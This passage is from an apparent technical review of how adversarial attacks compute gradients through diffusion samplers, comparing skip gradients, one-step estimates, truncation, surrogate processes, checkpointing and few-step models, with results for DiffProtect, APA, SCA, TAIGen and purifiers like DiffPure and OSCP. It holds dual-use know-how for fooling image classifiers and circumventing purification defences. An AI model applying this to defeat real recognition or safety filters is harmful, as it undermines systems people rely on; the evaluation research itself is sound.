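DiffProtect-fast replaces the sum with one term. It runs DDIM in reverse on the original photograph, saves the state $z_{t_0}$ at a chosen time and makes a one-step estimate from it at every attack iteration:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c} \approx -\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t_0}}{\bar\alpha_{t_0}}}\;\hat v\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(z_{t_0},t_0,c)}{\partial c},$$

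where $\hat v$ is the loss gradient at the estimate. The identity term has gone, because the code affects the image only through the network. A skip gradient would be zero here. The saved state also stays fixed during the attack, although in the real sampler a new code would change it. The approximation therefore leaves out the code's influence on the steps before $t_0$ as well as the refinement after it.

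Liu and colleagues tested 1,000 faces from each of two datasets. They attacked each of three recognition systems using gradients from other systems, so every success rate below is a transfer rate. A lower FID again means more natural images.

| Dataset and version | IRSE50 (%) | IR152 (%) | MobileFace (%) | FID | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, fast | 68.4 | 49.8 | 72.1 | 26.7 | 18.9 |
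| CelebA-HQ, full | 78.4 | 60.3 | 77.9 | 27.6 | 36.4 |
| FFHQ, fast | 50.8 | 47.6 | 47.0 | 26.4 | 18.3 |
| FFHQ, full | 57.7 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 26.1 | 35.9 |

The fast version of DiffProtect takes half the time, barely changes image quality and still beats every earlier method in the paper's comparison. But the full version does not use the exact gradient of its sampler either. It generates the final image with 100 denoising steps but uses only five in the attack loop, to save time and memory. The table therefore compares one step with five and does not test a gradient through all 100.

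The fast version makes one-fifth as many network calls in the attack loop but saves only half the time, because both versions also need 100 calls to encode the photograph and 100 to decode the result. The 50 attack iterations add 500 forward and backward calls in the full version and 100 in the fast one, for totals of 700 and 300. Spending the saved time on more iterations might not close the gap. In a separate test, raising the number of iterations from 10 to 50 increased success only from 60.5% to 63.1%.

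As Liu and colleagues moved $t_0$ from the clean end towards pure noise, success rose and then fell, peaking at 60% of the schedule, where FID also reached a local minimum. Near the clean end, $z_{t_0}$ already fixes almost everything about the picture, so the code can alter only small details. Near pure noise, blur dominates the single-step estimate. On the usual linear schedule, $\bar\alpha$ is only about 0.03 at the best point, which is noisier than "intermediate" suggests. The semantic code probably makes a single step workable at this noise level, because it describes the face and so narrows the range of images the network averages.

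Evidence from image protection also favours differentiating through the whole chain. To protect a photograph from editing, AdvDM adds noise to it once and maximizes the network's error in predicting that noise, which takes one network call. *DIA* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2025) instead differentiates the whole run of DDIM in reverse, one step at a time. It measures how well edited images match the editing prompt, where a lower score means better protection. The version of DIA that targets the reverse run scored 0.1 to 4.0 points lower than AdvDM in all nine combinations of editing tools, from starting scores of about 25. The two methods also maximize different losses, so the longer gradient may account for only part of the difference.

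### Truncated backpropagation

Another way to shorten the path is to run the whole sampler and differentiate only its last $K$ steps. Researchers use this mainly for reward tuning, which adjusts a diffusion model's weights so that its images score higher on a measure such as human preference. Like DiffProtect's code, the weights act at every step, so the gradient is again a sum over steps. Truncation keeps the terms for $t=1,\dots,K$ and drops the rest. Each remaining term is exact, because it depends only on the chain between its step and the finished image.

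Truncation has limited use in attacks because it works only for variables that enter the late steps directly, such as a prompt embedding or a latent perturbed near the end. If the attacker changes only the noise latent, every path to the loss runs through the first sampling step, so truncating the chain anywhere makes the gradient zero. The same is true of the input to an unguided purifier.

DRaFT (Clark et al.) backpropagates through only the last $K$ of 50 sampling steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In tests with $K$ set to 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50 on a human-preference reward, small values trained faster and reached better final scores. On an aesthetic reward, performance fell as $K$ rose above 10. The gradient's size exploded as the chain grew longer, and clipping it helped only partly. PGD's sign step removes the effect of the gradient's overall size, but an attacker who sums terms over the steps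 could still have the same problem if a few huge early terms outweigh the rest.

DRaFT with $K=1$ computes its loss on the finished image. An earlier method, ReFL, computes it on a one-step estimate of that image, made at a random point in the last 20 steps. The two performed similarly, with a slight advantage for DRaFT, so the blur in a one-step estimate seems to do little harm that late in sampling. Gradient variance mattered more. Adding fresh noise to the finished image two separate times and summing the resulting one-step gradients made training about twice as efficient and increased computation by about 10%.

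Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about $K$ in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. Their method, AlignProp, draws $K$ at random between 0 and 50 for each update. It reached an average human-preference reward of 3.30, compared with 3.14 for a fixed $K$ of 10 and 2.91 for $K=1$. Full backpropagation also failed in their experiments, and within two passes through the training data the model produced the same image for every prompt. Checkpointing had cut the memory requirement from 512 GB to 15 GB, so the failure was not due to a lack of memory.

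Random truncation reduces the bias towards late steps, as Prabhudesai and colleagues say, but does not remove it. A step 40 places from the end is included in about a fifth of the updates, and their formula does not scale up its contribution to compensate. AlignProp therefore gives early steps less weight than late ones but does not ignore them, which may be why it avoids the collapse.

To find out what early steps contribute, Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the tuned weights for ten steps at a time. Early steps mostly affected the content of the image, and late steps mostly affected its fine detail. A gradient truncated to the last steps therefore carries no direct information about how the content should change. *Reward Score Matching* (2026), an analysis of such methods, states formally that steps before the last $K$ receive zero guidance from the reward.

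Sharing weights across steps reduces this loss. Clark and colleagues found that tuning a model with $K=1$ changed its behavior throughout sampling, because the model used the new weights at every step. An attacker who optimizes one code shared by all steps gets the same benefit, but one who optimizes a separate prompt embedding for each step does not.

Clark and colleagues also tuned a model to make ResNet-50 label pictures of bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures, which Clark and colleagues attribute to the classifier's reliance on texture. A gradient confined to the last few steps would also favour texture, so repeating the experiment with different values of $K$ would help separate the two causes.

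### The surrogate process

Purifiers need a different shortcut, because the attacker's input enters at the start of the chain. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, rely on the fact that a sampler can remove a given amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. The defence keeps its full schedule. To compute a gradient, the attacker

1. adds noise to the image up to the defence's own level $t^*$;
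2. denoises it in $s$ evenly spaced steps, with gradient tracking on;
3. classifies the result and backpropagates through all $s$ steps to the input;
4. averages over several noise draws and updates the image.

The attacker then tests the finished image against the full defence. Lee and Kim used 20 steps instead of 100 against DiffPure. GDMP purifies an image four times in a row with 36 steps each time, and Lee and Kim kept the four rounds but cut each to six steps. With $s=1$, the surrogate's gradient is the gradient of the one-step estimate at $t^*$.

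In one test against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, the attack was much weaker with a four-step surrogate, which left robust accuracy at 62.9%, compared with 50.1% for ten steps and 46.8% for 20. However, a four-step surrogate was enough against a deterministic, ten-step version of the purifier. Robust accuracy was 36.4% with the surrogate and 36.0% with the full gradient, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

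In another test, Lee and Kim varied the surrogate from one step to 20 against a purifier that used its maximum number of steps. Adding steps made the attack only slightly stronger, and at a higher noise level it sometimes weakened the attack. This test used DDIM and its random predecessor DDPM, while the step sizes in the DiffPure test match that defence's continuous-time solver. Unlike DDPM, a basic stochastic solver adds noise even in its last step, and a coarse step adds a lot of it. This may explain why a four-step surrogate did so badly in the DiffPure test. Lee and Kim also point out that a shorter process involves less randomness, which could explain why extra steps sometimes weakened the attack.

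The surrogate's sampler does not have to match the defence's exactly. Using DDIM gradients against a DDPM defence, or the reverse, raised robust accuracy by 1.7 to 3.4 points compared with using the matching sampler.

Covering the right noise levels seems to matter more than the number of steps. Lee and Kim's own defence purifies an image eight times, with noise levels of 30, 50 and 125 on a 1,000-step scale, and takes 470 denoising steps in total. They attacked it with six surrogates:

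| Noise levels in the surrogate | Denoising steps at each | Total steps | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 125, 125 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 56.8 |
| 30, 50, 125 | 1, 1, 10 | 12 | 56.1 |
| 30, 50, 125 | 1, 1, 5 | 7 | 55.8 |
| 125, 125 | 5, 5 | 10 | 62.7 |
| 125 | 10 | 10 | 60.2 |
| 125 | 5 | 5 | 61.6 |

The top three surrogates are too close to rank, although one uses almost three times as many steps as another. Leaving out the two lower noise levels weakened the attack by at least three points. The comparison doesn't include an exact gradient, which might lower robust accuracy further.

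The method is harder to justify when a defence does more than denoise. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a one-step estimate at every denoising step and replace part of its low-frequency content with that of the input image. The input therefore affects the output through every step, as in GDMP. In a surrogate with fewer steps, the input enters at fewer points, so the surrogate may approximate the combined effect poorly even if it removes the same amount of noise.

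### Memory and network calls

The table orders the methods by how many network Jacobians they keep. It shows what one gradient requires for a 100-step sampler, when truncation keeps the last ten steps and the surrogate has 20 steps. One "set" of activations is the activations stored in memory from a single network call.

| Method | Network Jacobians kept | Sets of activations held | Forward calls | Backward calls |
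|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip gradient | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| One-step estimate from a saved state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated backpropagation | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Surrogate process | 20, from a coarser chain | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Checkpointing every step | 100 | 1 | 200 | 100 |

Truncation and the surrogate process can also use checkpointing, which reduces the activations they store to one set but adds 10 or 20 forward calls. Lee and Kim did not use checkpointing and could fit at most 20 steps in 40 GB of memory.

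With checkpointing available, the main advantage of a surrogate is speed. Lee and Kim estimate that one experiment with 30 network calls, 200 attack iterations and 20 noise draws takes almost ten days on an A100. Checkpointing all 100 steps would take five times as many forward and backward calls, or about seven weeks at the same speed. Defence papers from 2025 still use surrogates for their main white-box tests. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, for example, uses 20 steps instead of 100 against DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Pei and colleagues also use a surrogate, and they acknowledge that it is hard to judge how well such defences work because gradients are difficult to compute accurately and quickly.

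## Does a sampler with fewer steps solve the problem?

A surrogate process shortens the sampler only while the attacker computes the gradient. An attacker who generates the adversarial image can instead use a short sampler both to generate the image and to compute the gradient. The gradient can then be exact, and with few enough steps its computation fits in memory without checkpointing. But it is exact only for the short sampler, which may make worse images than the original sampler, reproduce the source photograph less faithfully, or turn the same noise latent into a different picture.

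### Skipping DDIM steps

DDIM can run with ten steps instead of 50 without retraining the model. The chain then has ten Jacobians, and ordinary backpropagation stores a fifth as many activations. At about 1.3 GB per step, the figure inferred earlier for *IDATA*'s attack on Stable Diffusion 2.0, the activations would take up 65 GB for 50 steps and 13 GB for ten. Guidance with two noise predictions per step roughly doubles both amounts.

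Image quality limits how few steps a sampler can use. In their survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that standard samplers need tens of network calls and that images visibly degrade with fewer than ten. Heek, Hoogeboom and Salimans (2024) explain in *Multistep Consistency Models* that DDIM's images become blurry with few steps because each step moves the state towards the blurred one-step estimate, and a longer step moves it further.

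The two-dimensional example from the skip-gradient section shows how much detail is lost with fewer steps. A sampler with many steps multiplies the wide direction by 1 and the narrow one by 0.1. With Stable Diffusion's noise schedule and evenly spaced steps, ten DDIM steps give 0.87 and 0.028, and four give 0.71 and 0.014. Fine variation shrinks to about a quarter of its proper size with ten steps and a seventh with four, while broad variation is mostly preserved.

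Using fewer steps also changes the gradient. For the output gradient $(1,-0.9)$, the many-step sampler's exact gradient is $(0.145,-0.045)$ and the ten-step sampler's is $(0.070,\,0.017)$, so the second coordinate changes sign. Each gradient is correct for its own sampler. The attack weakens only if the attacker optimizes with the short sampler and then makes the final image with a longer one, as DiffProtect does, using five steps for optimization and 100 for the final image.

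Skipping steps also makes it harder to recover the noise latent of a real photograph. The error of one reversed DDIM step grows roughly with the square of the step length, so cutting 50 steps to 10 makes each error about 25 times as large and the accumulated error about 5 times as large. ACA had to correct these errors even at 50 steps, because its guidance scale of 7.5 amplifies them.

Another way to shorten the chain is to perturb a latent nearer the clean end. In the *IDATA* experiments, Pan and colleagues found that attacks starting closer to the clean end transferred less well under the same limit on visible change. But starting closer reduces both the number of steps and the amount of noise, so this result doesn't show what happens when fewer steps cover the same range of noise.

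### Higher-order solvers

A higher-order solver takes long steps more accurately by estimating how the network's prediction is changing. DPM-Solver++, by Cheng Lu and colleagues, does this in its second-order multistep form by reusing the prediction from the previous step, so it still needs only one call per step. SCA uses the stochastic version with 10 to 20 steps. With $e_t$ for the network's prediction at $z_t$, and $n_t$ for the added noise, each step has the form

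$$z_{t-1} = A_t z_t + B_t e_t + C_t e_{t+1} + \sigma_t n_t .$$

The gradient is no longer a plain product of step Jacobians, because each prediction enters two steps. With $v_t = \partial\ell/\partial z_t$, the chain rule gives

$$v_t = A_t v_{t-1} + \big(B_t v_{t-1} + C_{t-1} v_{t-2}\big)\,\frac{\partial e_t}{\partial z_t},$$

where the $C$ term is absent at the last step. This still takes one backward pass per network call. Ordinary backpropagation handles the second route automatically, but checkpointing code that saves $e_{t+1}$ and treats it as a constant will lose it.

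SCA can reconstruct the photograph without small steps, because it chooses the added noise to connect its separately noised copies $z_t$ of the photograph,

$$n_t = \frac{z_{t-1}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the rest of the step. These noise maps absorb whatever error the solver makes, so the unperturbed run returns the original latent even with ten steps.

Pan and colleagues say that using 10 to 20 steps does not reduce image quality, but their tables compare SCA with ACA, not different step counts. Structural similarity to the original photograph, where 1 means identical, was 0.82 for SCA and 0.51 for ACA. On five measures that score an image without reference to the original, each attack scored better on two and they tied on one. These results are evidence that a short sampler can produce good images in an attack, but they don't isolate the effect of the solver, because SCA also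 has longer captions and the noise maps.

The short sampler also did not give SCA an exact gradient. Pan and colleagues report that direct differentiation still ran out of memory, so they used random gradient-free estimates. By the estimate above, storing the activations for 20 steps with guidance would take about 52 GB, too much for a 40 GB A100. Checkpointing would have reduced this to the activations for one step.

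### Where SCA's speed-up comes from

SCA takes 9.85 seconds per image on an A100. Pan and colleagues compare this with the 125.33 seconds published for ACA and describe SCA as about 12 times faster (the ratio is 12.7). They attribute the speedup to both the new inversion method and DPM-Solver++, but they report no run that separates the two effects.

ACA's published breakdown lets us estimate how much of SCA's time saving comes from finding the latent faster. ACA takes 60 seconds to find the latent and another 65.33 to perturb it. Most of the first part is spent tuning the embedding of the empty prompt, with ten updates at each of 50 steps, and every update needs a backward pass through the network. SCA instead uses noise maps, which need one prediction per step. Removing the first part entirely would make ACA 1.9 times faster and save 60 seconds, about half of the total time SCA saves.

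The remaining factor is 6.6, from 65.33 seconds to 9.85. Cutting 50 steps to between 10 and 20 explains a factor of 2.5 to 5, which leaves a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 unexplained. The unexplained factor is actually larger, because SCA's gradient estimate needs extra sampling runs that ACA's doesn't. Early stopping could account for some of it. Pan and colleagues describe the loop as running "until the attack is successful" in one place, although their algorithm lists a fixed number of iterations.

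Chen and colleagues had been more optimistic about ACA itself. They cited a method that cuts the number of sampling steps at least 20-fold and concluded that ACA could in theory take close to 6 seconds per image. That figure is 125.33 seconds divided by 20, which assumes that finding the latent would speed up by the same factor as the attack.

A 20-fold cut would leave two or three of ACA's 50 steps. The reverse DDIM run that starts ACA relies on small steps, so it would be badly inaccurate with so few. The correction might also be unavailable, because some distilled models take the guidance scale as an input and make one prediction instead of two, which removes the separate empty-prompt prediction that ACA tunes. The decoder and classifier passes in each attack iteration would take as long as before. An attack with a distilled model could plausibly take six seconds, but it would need a different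 way to reproduce the photograph.

### Distilled and consistency models

Distillation trains a student network to cover in one step what a teacher, the original model, covers in several. In progressive distillation, one student step replaces two teacher steps, the student becomes the next teacher, and the procedure repeats. A consistency model learns to jump directly from any point on a sampling trajectory to its clean end. Its defining property is that two states on the same trajectory give the same output:

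$$f(z_t,t)=f(z_{t'},t'), \qquad f(z_t,t)=c_{\text{skip}}(t)\,z_t+c_{\text{out}}(t)\,F_\theta(z_t,t).$$

The coefficients make $f$ return its input unchanged at the clean end of the trajectory. In latent consistency models, $F_\theta$ is often the one-step estimate from the previous section, computed with a retrained network, so the gradient needs the same single forward and backward call. An ordinary network's estimate is a blurred average, but an ideal consistency model returns the one image at the end of the trajectory, so its Jacobian is the same as the many-step sampler's.

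A trained student only approximates its teacher. Even if its images are close to the teacher's, its derivatives may not be, because training compares only outputs. For example, adding $0.01\sin(100x)$ to a function never changes its value by more than 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 1. This mismatch would matter to an attacker who used the student to compute gradients for the teacher, but not to one who submits the student's own image.

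Heek and colleagues measured how quality depends on the number of calls. Their students divide the range of noise into segments and jump to the end of one segment at a time. The table gives FID (lower is better) for their larger ImageNet models:

| Network calls | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
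| 512, undistilled | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Most of the quality loss occurs when the sampler is cut to one or two calls. An attacker with enough memory for four or eight sets of activations could therefore backpropagate exactly through a generator whose images score about as well as a 512-step model's. For comparison, ten-step DDIM has a published FID of 18.7 at the smaller size, though with a different network.

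Heek and colleagues also started a 16-step text-to-image student and a 100-step DDIM sampler from the same noise, and found mostly minor differences between the images. The student took 3.2 seconds and DDIM took 39. The similarity of the images suggests that, at 16 steps, a noise latent still produces much the same image as it does with DDIM. They don't show this comparison for one step.

These models are hard to invert. A one-step model has no chain of small steps to run in reverse. The attacker can search for a latent by gradient descent on the reconstruction error, which is practical when each attempt takes one call, but there may be no latent that reproduces the photograph closely. Adding moderate noise to the photograph and denoising it keeps the picture roughly the same but loses some detail. SCA's noise maps would not fully solve the problem either, because a consistency sampler with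 several calls adds noise between them but none after the last, so no noise map can correct the final error.

### Attacks that call themselves few-step

As of December 2026, no published attack on an image classifier appears to use a consistency model, a "turbo" model or any other one-step generator, so apparently nobody has compared such an attack with a multistep version under equal settings. The closest work is Jiang and colleagues' test of sampler length in their own attack, APA. A comparison of one-step and multistep attacks would need equal iterations and perturbation limits, because an exact gradient does not guarantee success. In *You Only Look One Step* (2025), full backpropagation through a 30-step sampler fooled ResNet-50 only about half the time.

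The closest claim is in *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which advertises adversarial images from "only 3-20 sampling steps". This range counts only the steps at which the attack intervenes. The sampler still runs its full schedule, and the attack intervenes at 20 of 100 steps on ImageNet and three of 50 on the face dataset CelebA-HQ. At each of these steps, TAIGen changes the partly noisy image using the classifier's gradient at that image, so it is a form of guidance and never differentiates the sampler.

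TAIGen took 12 seconds per ImageNet image on a V100, or 6.6 with early stopping. Roy and colleagues compared this with ACA's published time on an A100, a faster card. Much of the speedup probably comes from running the sampler once per image, whereas ACA reruns it for every attack iteration. Against the classifier whose gradients it used, TAIGen succeeded on 50% to 95% of ImageNet images, depending on the classifier, while ordinary PGD succeeded on 100%. TAIGen transferred better than PGD in every pairing they list.

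When Roy and colleagues attacked five sampler steps on CelebA-HQ, they fooled a gender classifier 99.6% of the time. The rate fell to 77.8% with three steps and 37.8% with one, even though the one-step version could change pixels twice as much. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means closer to the original, rose from 29.2 decibels with five steps to 30.8 with three and 31.5 with one. In their abstract, they claim more than 30 decibels on every dataset, but the five-step version falls short of that here.

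*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses no sampler. It perturbs the latent that Stable Diffusion's decoder takes as input, so computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating only through the decoder and the classifier. The decoder keeps the perturbation smooth and mostly low-frequency. However, no denoising network moves the altered latent back towards natural images, and the attack relies on a soft limit on pixel changes to keep the picture close to the original.

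### One-step purification

Defenders have adopted one-step models sooner. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam et al., 2024) builds a purifier, OSCP, from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and *DBLP* (2025) also uses consistency distillation for purification. OSCP encodes the image, adds noise to the latent, removes it with one network call and decodes the result. An edge map of the input guides the network so that the image keeps its shape. OSCP purifies an ImageNet image in about 0.1 seconds, compared with about 11 seconds for DiffPure on the same GPU.

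OSCP's speed did not reduce image quality. With the same noise setting, its purified images were slightly closer to the clean originals than DiffPure's on all three measures that Lei and colleagues used.

Using fewer steps also makes a defence faster to attack. Ordinary backpropagation can easily handle a single network call. If a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, computing a gradient through OSCP takes about 0.2 seconds, and an attack with 100 iterations and 20 noise draws takes about seven minutes per image. The same attack on DiffPure with checkpointing would take about 18 hours if the draws ran one after another.

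Two complications remain. The Canny edge detector uses thresholds to decide which pixels are edges, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation gives no information about how to add or remove an edge. An attacker would have to substitute a smooth approximation. Attacking a deployed defence that drew fresh noise on each run would also still require averaging over random runs. Lei and colleagues argue that averaging is unnecessary because a consistency model is deterministic, but this is true only of the denoising. The noise added beforehand is random, although they fixed the random seed in their experiments.

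OSCP's main result is 74.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet with ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with pixel changes of up to 4/255. The attacks appear to have targeted the classifier alone, without the purifier, which makes this a weak test. An off-the-shelf consistency model, without OSCP's edge guidance or special training, reached 72.4% in a similar test.

OSCP kept 59.0% accuracy on ResNet-50 and 34.1% on the transformer ViT-B against ten iterations of Diff-PGD with changes of up to 8/255. DiffPure kept 53.8% and 16.6%, but at a much lower noise level (100 on the 1,000-step scale, against OSCP's 250), so the comparison does not show one-step purification is more robust. Lei and colleagues call this attack adaptive but do not make clear whether its gradients came from OSCP's own network or from the denoiser built into Diff-PGD. A stronger test would use an exact gradient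 through OSCP's single call, with an approximation for the edge detector, and would take minutes per image.

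## How much attack strength does an approximate gradient cost?

The best available test compares two versions of Jiang and colleagues' APA attack, one with the skip gradient (APA-SG) and one with checkpointing (APA-GC). They did equally well on the classifier whose gradients they used, but APA-GC fooled unseen classifiers about 12 percentage points more often. APA-GC also ran a much shorter sampler, so gradient accuracy may explain only part of its lead.

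### The two versions of APA

APA first adapts the diffusion model to the photograph by training LoRA weights, a small set of add-on parameters, on that one image with the usual noise-prediction loss, so that disturbing the noise latent changes the generated picture less. It then runs DDIM in reverse to find the latent and attacks it for ten iterations. It uses the same update as ACA, with normalized momentum and a sign step of 0.04 per coordinate, but its perturbation limit is 0.4, four times ACA's.

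The second stage also uses the step-by-step guidance described in the first section and a technique called diffusion augmentation. Diffusion augmentation averages each one-step image estimate that the sampler produces along the way with the finished image. It randomly pads, resizes and brightens the results, then averages the classifier's loss over them. Both additions apply only in the last ten sampler steps.

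Jiang and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 ImageNet images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ten classifiers (six convolutional networks and four transformers). They used four of the classifiers in turn as the substitute, each time measuring transfer on the other nine.

| Substitute classifier | APA-SG, transfer (%) | APA-GC, transfer (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 65.85 | 77.48 | 11.6 |
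| MobileNet-V2 | 72.14 | 87.01 | 14.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.32 | 88.02 | 12.7 |
| ViT-B | 66.21 | 74.82 | 8.6 |

The mean gain is 11.9 points. White-box success changed little. With ResNet-50, it was 99.6% for APA-SG and 99.7% for APA-GC, a difference of one image. It rose from 98.1% to 99.4% with MobileViT-S and fell from 99.2% to 98.4% with ViT-B.

The exact gradient improved transfer most on the models that were hardest to fool. Images made on ResNet-50 fooled the transformer Swin-B 45.7% of the time with the skip gradient and 63.8% with the exact one. On ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, the rate rose from 90.1% to 98.4%, so there was little room for a larger gain.

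With ViT-B as the substitute model, average success against twelve defences rose from 63.6% with APA-SG to 70.2% with APA-GC. APA-GC did better on every defence except ViT-B-CvSt, a vision transformer trained on adversarial examples, where it succeeded 42.1% of the time and APA-SG 45.6%. ACA beat both with 51.1%. Sampling error on the difference between APA-SG and APA-GC is roughly 2 points, so the reversal may be partly chance, but the usual gain is certainly missing. Adversarial training alone doesn't explain this, because APA-GC did better than APA-SG on the three adversarially trained Inception models in the same test.

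The stronger attack did not obviously damage the images more. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, APA-GC's images were slightly closer to the originals on LPIPS (0.23 against 0.25, lower is closer) and structural similarity (0.69 against 0.67), and scored higher on both aesthetic measures. They were slightly further from the originals on CLIP score, which compares what the images depict (0.83 against 0.86).

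An independent rerun found a similar difference in attack strength but less favourable image quality. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran both versions against eleven classifiers, several of which were not in the original test. Average accuracy fell to 28.0% under APA-SG and 17.7% under APA-GC, and APA-GC was stronger on every classifier. On four adversarially trained models, average accuracy was 26.0% and 16.5%. But APA-GC's FID was 72.0, the worst of the unrestricted attacks they compared, against 65.2 for APA-SG and 57.8 for clean images. FID compares whole sets of images, so it can detect a shift shared across the set even when each image stays fairly close to its original. Some of APA-GC's extra transfer may have come from such a shift.

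### Ten steps against fifty

APA-SG used 50 sampler steps, while APA-GC used ten to save time. Every comparison in the original test therefore changes both the gradient method and the number of steps, and so does the rerun if it kept each version's default number of steps.

Write $S_{GC}(T)$ and $S_{SG}(T)$ for the transfer success of each version with $T$ steps. The published gap splits into two parts:

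$$S_{GC}(10)-S_{SG}(50) = \big[S_{GC}(50)-S_{SG}(50)\big] + \big[S_{GC}(10)-S_{GC}(50)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the gradient at 50 steps, and the second is the effect of shortening the sampler under an exact gradient. Jiang and colleagues varied $T$ for APA-GC with ResNet-50 as the substitute, and report that the attack was weaker with fewer or more than ten steps. If it keeps weakening up to 50 steps, the second bracket is positive, and the exact gradient adds less than 12.7 points at that length and may add nothing.

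With ten steps, the attack strength lost to an approximate gradient depends on which ten steps are used. They could be long steps that cover the whole range from pure noise, or the last ten of a 50-step schedule, in which case the attack perturbs a latent that is already mostly image. Jiang and colleagues write that APA-SG uses "the entire inversion step of T=50", which suggests that they are the last ten of 50.

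In the two-dimensional example, with output gradient $(1,-0.5)$ and an ideal sampler starting from pure noise, the skip gradient's sign step achieved 30% of the exact step's increase. It achieves about 60% when the sampler starts ten steps from the end of a 50-step schedule, where $\bar\alpha$ is about 0.75 in Stable Diffusion, and about 10% when the sampler takes ten long steps from pure noise. So APA-SG at ten steps might be much better or much worse than at 50, depending on where those steps start.

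The share of sampling steps that use guidance also changes with $T$. Guidance acts in the last ten steps, which is a fifth of APA-SG's sampler and all of APA-GC's. Jiang and colleagues blame insufficient guidance for the weaker results below ten steps, so guidance clearly affects the outcome.

### Why a longer exact chain can weaken an attack

Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline above ten steps to "bias introduced by overly deep gradient chains". "Bias" seems the wrong word, since checkpointing gives the correct derivative for a chain of any length. More likely, as the chain gets longer, the derivative becomes a poor predictor of the effect of a realistically sized update.

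A product of many Jacobians can be ill-conditioned, meaning that it stretches a few directions enormously and shrinks most of the others. The gradient then points almost entirely along the stretched directions, where the slope may change within a very short distance. The function $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ shows this rapid change in one dimension. Its slope is negative at about 47% of points, yet a step of 1 to the right always raises it by at least 0.8. An attacker taking steps of that size would always choose the right direction by assuming a slope of 1, but would choose the wrong one nearly half the time by using the exact slope.

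APA takes fairly large steps. Each coordinate of a pure-noise latent has a standard deviation of 1, so one iteration moves the latent by 4% of its typical length, and ten can move it by 40%. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no one has published measurements of how far APA's exact gradient remains accurate along such a step.

A change in the gradient's overall size can't be the reason, because APA normalizes the gradient and takes its sign. Such changes affect other methods more. *You Only Look One Step* shows that the gradient with respect to the network's weights grows sharply with the number of steps it passes through. *My Face Is Mine, Not Yours* (2025), which protects portraits against face swapping, reports that gradients vanished over the full chain.

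The number of sampling steps may matter less than where they fall along the trajectory. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) uses a diffusion sampler to obtain gradients for discrete choices. There, adding steps made optimization worse only when the trajectory ran very close to its clean end, and the cause was unstable gradients rather than sampling error. When the trajectory stopped earlier, extra steps had little effect.

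Ten steps is not a general limit either, and the best length seems to depend on the attack. With exact gradients, transfer in Pan and colleagues' *IDATA* experiments kept improving up to 20 steps, the longest chain that stayed within their limit on visible change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attacks purifiers through a short DDIM stand-in. Its attacks transferred worst with one denoising step, and the gains levelled off after three.

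### What success on the substitute hides

White-box success measures whether an image's label changes, not how far the attack goes after that. An attack that barely crosses the decision boundary at the tenth iteration scores the same as one that crosses at the second iteration and keeps going. The attack that crosses earlier has raised the substitute's loss much further, which may be why it fools other classifiers. APA-GC could therefore be far more effective on the substitute than APA-SG, even though their white-box success rates are nearly equal (99.6% and 99.7%).

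Jiang and colleagues' ablation on ResNet-50 shows how little the white-box figure reveals:

| Variable | Step guidance | Augmentation | Gradient | White-box (%) | Transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | no | no | Skip | 96.8 | 48.28 |
| Latent | yes | no | Skip | 99.7 | 54.88 |
| Latent | no | yes | Skip | 92.1 | 62.38 |
| Latent | yes | yes | Skip | 99.6 | 75.32 |
| Latent | yes | yes | Exact | 99.7 | 88.02 |
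| Prompt | yes | yes | Exact | 99.5 | 62.08 |

Two versions with 99.7% white-box success differ by 33 percentage points in transfer success. The version with the lowest white-box success, 92.1%, transfers better than a version with 99.7%. Adding augmentation and guidance to the skip gradient raised transfer success by 27 points, more than twice the gain from switching to APA-GC.

*IDATA*'s comparison on the same substitute shows the same pattern. Four attacks reached 100% white-box success, but their average transfer ranged from 40.5% to 60.9%. IDATA had the best transfer, 62.7%, with 97.7% white-box success. *NatADiff* (2025) also reports much better transfer than competing attacks, with comparable white-box success.

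A more accurate gradient can even make transfer worse. In the two-dimensional example, the substitute's output gradient is $(1,-0.5)$. If the target's is $(0.5,-1)$, the two classifiers look similar, with a cosine of 0.8 between their gradients. The exact method raises both values of the latent, which increases the substitute's loss by $0.5\,\eta$ and lowers the target's by the same amount. The skip gradient raises the first value and lowers the second, which increases both losses by $0.15\,\eta$. The exact method transfers worse here because the sampler suppresses changes in the direction where the classifiers agree and preserves changes in the direction where they disagree.

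Real samplers may do the opposite. A diffusion model preserves the directions in which natural images vary, and classifiers trained on natural images plausibly respond to those directions in similar ways. That would give the exact gradient an advantage on transfer beyond its advantage on the substitute, which fits APA's results. But this argument is about typical classifiers, so it may not apply to ViT-B-CvSt.

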